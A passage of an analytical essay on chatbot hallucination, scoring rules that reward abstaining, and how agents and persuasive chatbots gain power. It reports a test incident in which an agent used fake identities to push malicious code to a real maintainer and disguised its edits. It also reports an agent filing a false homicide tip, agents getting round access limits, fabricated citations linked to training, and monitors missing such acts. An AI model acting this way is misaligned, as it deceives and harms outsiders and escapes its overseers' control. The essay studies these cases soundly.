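The birthday proof covers facts too rare to learn, while NewsGuard tests false claims that many websites repeat. A chatbot that finds such a claim through search and repeats it is relying on a bad source rather than guessing. Kalai and colleagues mention errors in the training data as a separate cause. Their account explains invented court cases much better than repeated propaganda.

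The account also puts much of the responsibility on benchmarks, though developers decide what to reward in training. GPT-5-mini abstained often even though the same benchmarks were in use, so public test scoring does not force a company to release a model that guesses. A competing explanation is the influence of the people who rate answers during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which teaches a model to sound sure. Both pressures discourage abstention, so a fall in abstention alone cannot show which one caused it.

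*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), an experiment published in November, only partly supports the idea that training rewards fabrication. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Training after the first stage raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources also increased fabrication more in models with this later training than in those without it, by 47.8 percentage points in the main analysis.

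Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. The larger analysis had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a model that has only learned to follow instructions will also produce sources when asked. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results.

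Other researchers doubt that any scoring rule could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would pay for such a limited program, so in practice developers need to know how many correct answers they must give up to avoid each wrong one.

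The proposed scoring also has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know", so it doesn't account for the size of an error or give separate credit for a useful hedge or for asking the user a question.

### Tests that give credit for abstaining

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model that abstains on every question scores zero. The index runs from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

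The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and gives GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%. GPT-5.5 failed to answer the other 43% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of the whole test, and declined to answer about 6%. The website divides 86 by 57 and reports that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but the correct calculation is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65.

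These figures put GPT-5.5 at about 20 on the index, well above the leader of November 2025. It answered many questions correctly, but when it didn't, it almost always gave a wrong answer rather than declining. Claude Opus 4.7 declined far more often, which fits with Anthropic's models hedging more on Google's easy questions. All three models date from the first half of 2026, and their makers have since replaced them, so these rates don't describe GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

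SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that Google researchers published in 2025, discourages guessing much less. Its main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers from *a* attempts on *n* questions, the score is 2*c*/(*n* + *a*). One more guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro led at publication with 55.6%, so guessing would have helped it at any confidence above 28%. A guess at 30% confidence, which loses an average of 0.4 points under a one-point penalty, would still have raised its score. Google later reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but a higher score on this test can come from more knowledge without better decisions about when to decline.

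### Three reasons for fewer refusals

A chatbot may decline less often because it knows more, because its developer has removed needless refusals, or because it has become overconfident. Asking the same questions under three sets of instructions would help to separate them:

- If the instructions require a best guess every time, the score shows how much the system knows.
- If they say nothing about guessing, the refusals show what users normally get. Comparing them with the forced answers reveals how many concerned questions the system could have answered.
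- If they state a penalty for errors, the answers show whether the system holds back when it should.

More knowledge is the least worrying of the three explanations, and it accounts for part of the trend. Search gives a chatbot facts that its model lacks, as the Stanford news test showed. Developers have also cut refusals on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models were much less likely to refuse harmless requests. Users are better off when a chatbot answers a question such as how to kill a process on a computer, rather than refusing because it mistakes the question for one about violence.

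There is strong evidence that particular models are overconfident, but weaker evidence that overconfidence has grown over time. The penalty experiment tested models from a single period, and NewsGuard tests different claims each round. Among questions that chatbots answered, the rate of falsehoods rose from 26% to 35% between the two August audits but halved between the two July audits. Zhou and colleagues found a rise between generations, but only up to GPT-4.

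Nobody has shown that wide use causes any of this. Use grew over the same years in which companies added search, enlarged their models and changed their training, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible. Naboulsi's results show that fabrication can rise sharply during a developer's training, before the public has used the model. Wide use could plausibly contribute through commercial pressure, since people may leave a product that often refuses, or through training on users' approval, which OpenAI says contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them on users' ratings, and compare how often each gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

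## Acting and persuading: whether chatbots gain power in use

A wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly because it sends the message, submits the form or changes the code itself. A system can gain power through wider permissions or more influence over people, whether or not it wants power.

In the best-documented cases of agents acting against outsiders in 2026, testers had given the agents open internet access. The largest measured shifts in political opinion came from chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people.

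### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on simulated computer networks to find out how much they could help an attacker. In July 2026 it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It also deliberately switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so the models were not in the form the public gets.

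In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The institute counted 19 such actions. Two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs (21%) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and one agent left public notes that later agents used on the same challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct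 "a severe form of dishonesty".

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

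The institute had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they did not break out of their test environment. They had no permission to act against anyone outside it, but no instruction explicitly forbade this, because the institute had assumed that models with safety training did not need such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

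The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

### What the model wrote and what it did

In its working notes, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply mistaken real people for simulated ones, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the run in a simulation with no internet connection. They paused it just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue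 or asked it about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. After all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would cause harm. A model's correct answer to a question about a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule during a long task.

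Many of the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated were poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it was probably driven by a tendency to finish the task. However, they had no details of the model's training, and what a model writes while working may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Nothing they report suggests that the model sought power for its own sake, but their experiments were built around one kind of task and so provide little evidence either way.

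The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge started with a summary of failed attempts at the permitted target. The table gives the share of runs in which the model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
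| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because every scenario was a hacking task in which the permitted route had seemingly failed. Some of the low scores may also overstate the models' restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason in their notes was a practical obstacle, so GPT-5.5's 0% may partly reflect what it was unable to do.

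The newer Claude models usually held back on the grounds that an attack was harmful or out of bounds. But they also noted that they might be in a behavioural test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training.

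GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not reflect how it would behave on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its notes that the results it was getting were fabricated.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less dramatic cases, in which Claude models exploited a basic flaw in a server's software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a credential, and evaded limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

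Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to send in a tip about having seen "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.

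The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The model filled an empty box with plausible text, as other models have filled legal briefs with plausible but invented cases. No motive is needed to explain this. In a chat window the invented sentence would have been harmless, but because the model could submit forms, it became a false report to the police.

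None of these cases gives a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic searched its records after four earlier incidents in which a setup error had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests severe cases were rare in those records, but the result depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its automatic monitors would probably have missed an incident involving Mythos 5, because that model's faulty reasoning made the action look acceptable.

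The agents in the Princeton study broke fewer rules as they became more accurate, but in that test they handled customer service and had a short list of permitted actions. Writing rules for changing a flight is easier than writing rules for every form on the web.

### How much freedom users give agents

Most people never run an agent with its filters off, but records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how much freedom users give it. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically.

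New users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do it in more than 40%, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5% for beginners. Many people thus seem to stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits files, since most edits are easy to undo, but it is less suitable for an agent that sends messages or payments.

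*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also found that the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it.

The rise in automatic approval may reflect growing trust, but it may also occur because less trusting users leave. People who reach 750 sessions are those who did not give up on the product, so someone who quit after an agent ruined their files in the first week would be missing from the experienced group. Following the same people over time would help show how much of the rise comes from users changing their habits.

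Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but few people would leave an agent unsupervised on work it gets wrong half the time. The five hours is also a person's working time, so it is not comparable with 45 minutes of an agent's running time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it earns more when people delegate more.

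Use has grown too. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also reported that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### How far a chatbot can shift political opinions

The largest experiment on chatbots' influence took place between December 2024 and May 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for and what style of persuasion to use. A control group had no persuasive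 conversation.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 11.8 points further than the control condition, compared with 10.5 points for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok 3, and 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A conversation with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message written by the same model.

A shift of 10 points could mean that many people moved from mild disagreement to indifference, which might never affect a vote, rather than that one person in ten changed sides. The effect also shrank over time. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift, so an initial 10 points would have fallen to about four.

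Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

- Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.
- Choosing each reply with a second model, which predicted which of a dozen or more drafts would change the person's mind most, added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones.
- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.
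- Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points.

The small benefit of personal information is surprising because many warnings about AI propaganda concern messages tailored to each voter. A persuader also doesn't need a leading company's model. The reply-choosing method raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough for a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

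Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. A model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combination would therefore produce about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 on average.

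Persuasiveness depended on how many claims a model made, and does not seem to have come from the inaccurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise significantly. A model that makes more claims when pushed to persuade also makes more errors, and the person talking to it has little time to check the claims.

### Paid participants and ordinary users

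Participants in the British experiment had signed up for a paid survey that gave them a political argument to read, whereas people at home can close the window or change the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey. Participants could stop after two exchanges for the same pay, but on average they continued for seven, over about nine minutes. This partly addresses the concern, though people who join paid surveys may be more willing than most to read a long argument.

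A chatbot's total effect on opinion depends heavily on how many people talk to it. If a campaign's chatbot moves everyone who finishes a conversation by 10 points, but only 2% of voters finish one, average opinion among all voters shifts by 0.2 points. A month later, the shift would be less than 0.1 points if the effect fades as it did for GPT-4o. A chatbot that people already use daily has a much bigger audience, but its developer has not normally told it to persuade them to take one side of an issue.

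Evidence from outside such experiments is thin. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but these reports don't establish whether it works. The paper's own experiments compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. They show that AI can now persuade better than the best human persuaders, at least in writing, but not how many voters would choose to take part in such a conversation.

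Chatbots can also influence people without being told to. This is not always harmful, since the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people slightly more accurate.

### Handing over judgement

Users sometimes ask a chatbot to make a decision for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched for such cases in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service, using automated tools that hid the text from the researchers. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Relying on a chatbot does not by itself count as disempowerment. Neither does losing a skill, such as finding the way without GPS, unless a person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

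A single conversation rarely reveals what a person believes or later does, so the team mostly rated the potential for harm:

- In reality distortion, a conversation could lead to false beliefs. In some chats, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.
- In value judgement distortion, the user leaves a moral verdict to the chatbot, for example on whether a partner is "toxic" or "narcissistic".
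- In action distortion, the user leaves a personal decision or action to it. Some users had Claude write every message in a romance, including instructions on how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

Severe cases were uncommon. The most frequent kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A service with 100 million conversations could have up to 100,000 such cases. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so a chatbot used mostly for personal matters could have a higher overall rate even with the same model. Some conversations showed actual harm, with users expressing regrets such as "it wasn't me" after sending messages Claude had drafted.

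The trend comes from a different set of conversations, which users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the models. Users may have come to trust the chatbot more, or different people may have started rating conversations.

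Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. As with sycophancy, a developer that trains on approval could therefore reinforce what it should discourage. The team also tested a model built to give helpful, honest and harmless answers high scores during training. It too sometimes scored the answer with more potential for disempowerment higher. But a high rating doesn't prove that the answer was a mistake, because someone in distress may have good reasons to want a clear instruction.

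Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the ratings. Anthropic has an obvious reason to find low rates in its own product, although it also reported that the rates were rising and that users approved of the worrying conversations. The study also has no comparison group. People also ask friends and internet forums to judge their partners or write their messages, and nobody knows whether Claude's users would have kept more of their own judgement if they had done that instead.

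### Model, permissions or number of users

Researchers have to hold everything else constant to see how much of a change in power comes from the model. In the simulated hacking challenges, all eight models had the same kind of task and tools, yet their rates of attempted attack ranged from 0% to 60%. That difference comes from the models, though some of it may reflect whether they recognised the test. The two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion experiment were probably about the same size and differed mainly in their later training, which made one more persuasive than the other by over three points. OpenAI keeps that training secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether users' ratings contributed.

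Chatbots can act on these tendencies only as far as their permissions allow. Without an outside connection, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer, whatever it wrote in its notes, and Haiku 4.5 could not have sent anything to the police. People granted those connections and can withdraw them, as the institute and Anthropic both did in part. In Claude Code, too, users grant the extra freedom by changing a setting.

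The damage that a model and its permissions allow also grows with the number of users. Suppose people run a million agent sessions a month and automatically approve every action in 20% of them. If one in 100,000 of those unsupervised sessions does serious damage, there would be two damaging sessions a month. If the number of sessions doubled and the share with automatic approval rose to 40%, the same model would cause eight. A new model with half the rate of serious damage would reduce that to four, still twice the original number.

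Wide use can therefore give chatbots more power even when the models stay the same, because they reach more people and get broader permissions. It is less clear whether use also changes how the models tend to behave. The rise in conversations where people hand over judgement could come from newer models, growing trust or a change in who gives feedback. A study could separate the effect of the model from that of its users by randomly giving similar users an older or a newer model and following both groups for several months.
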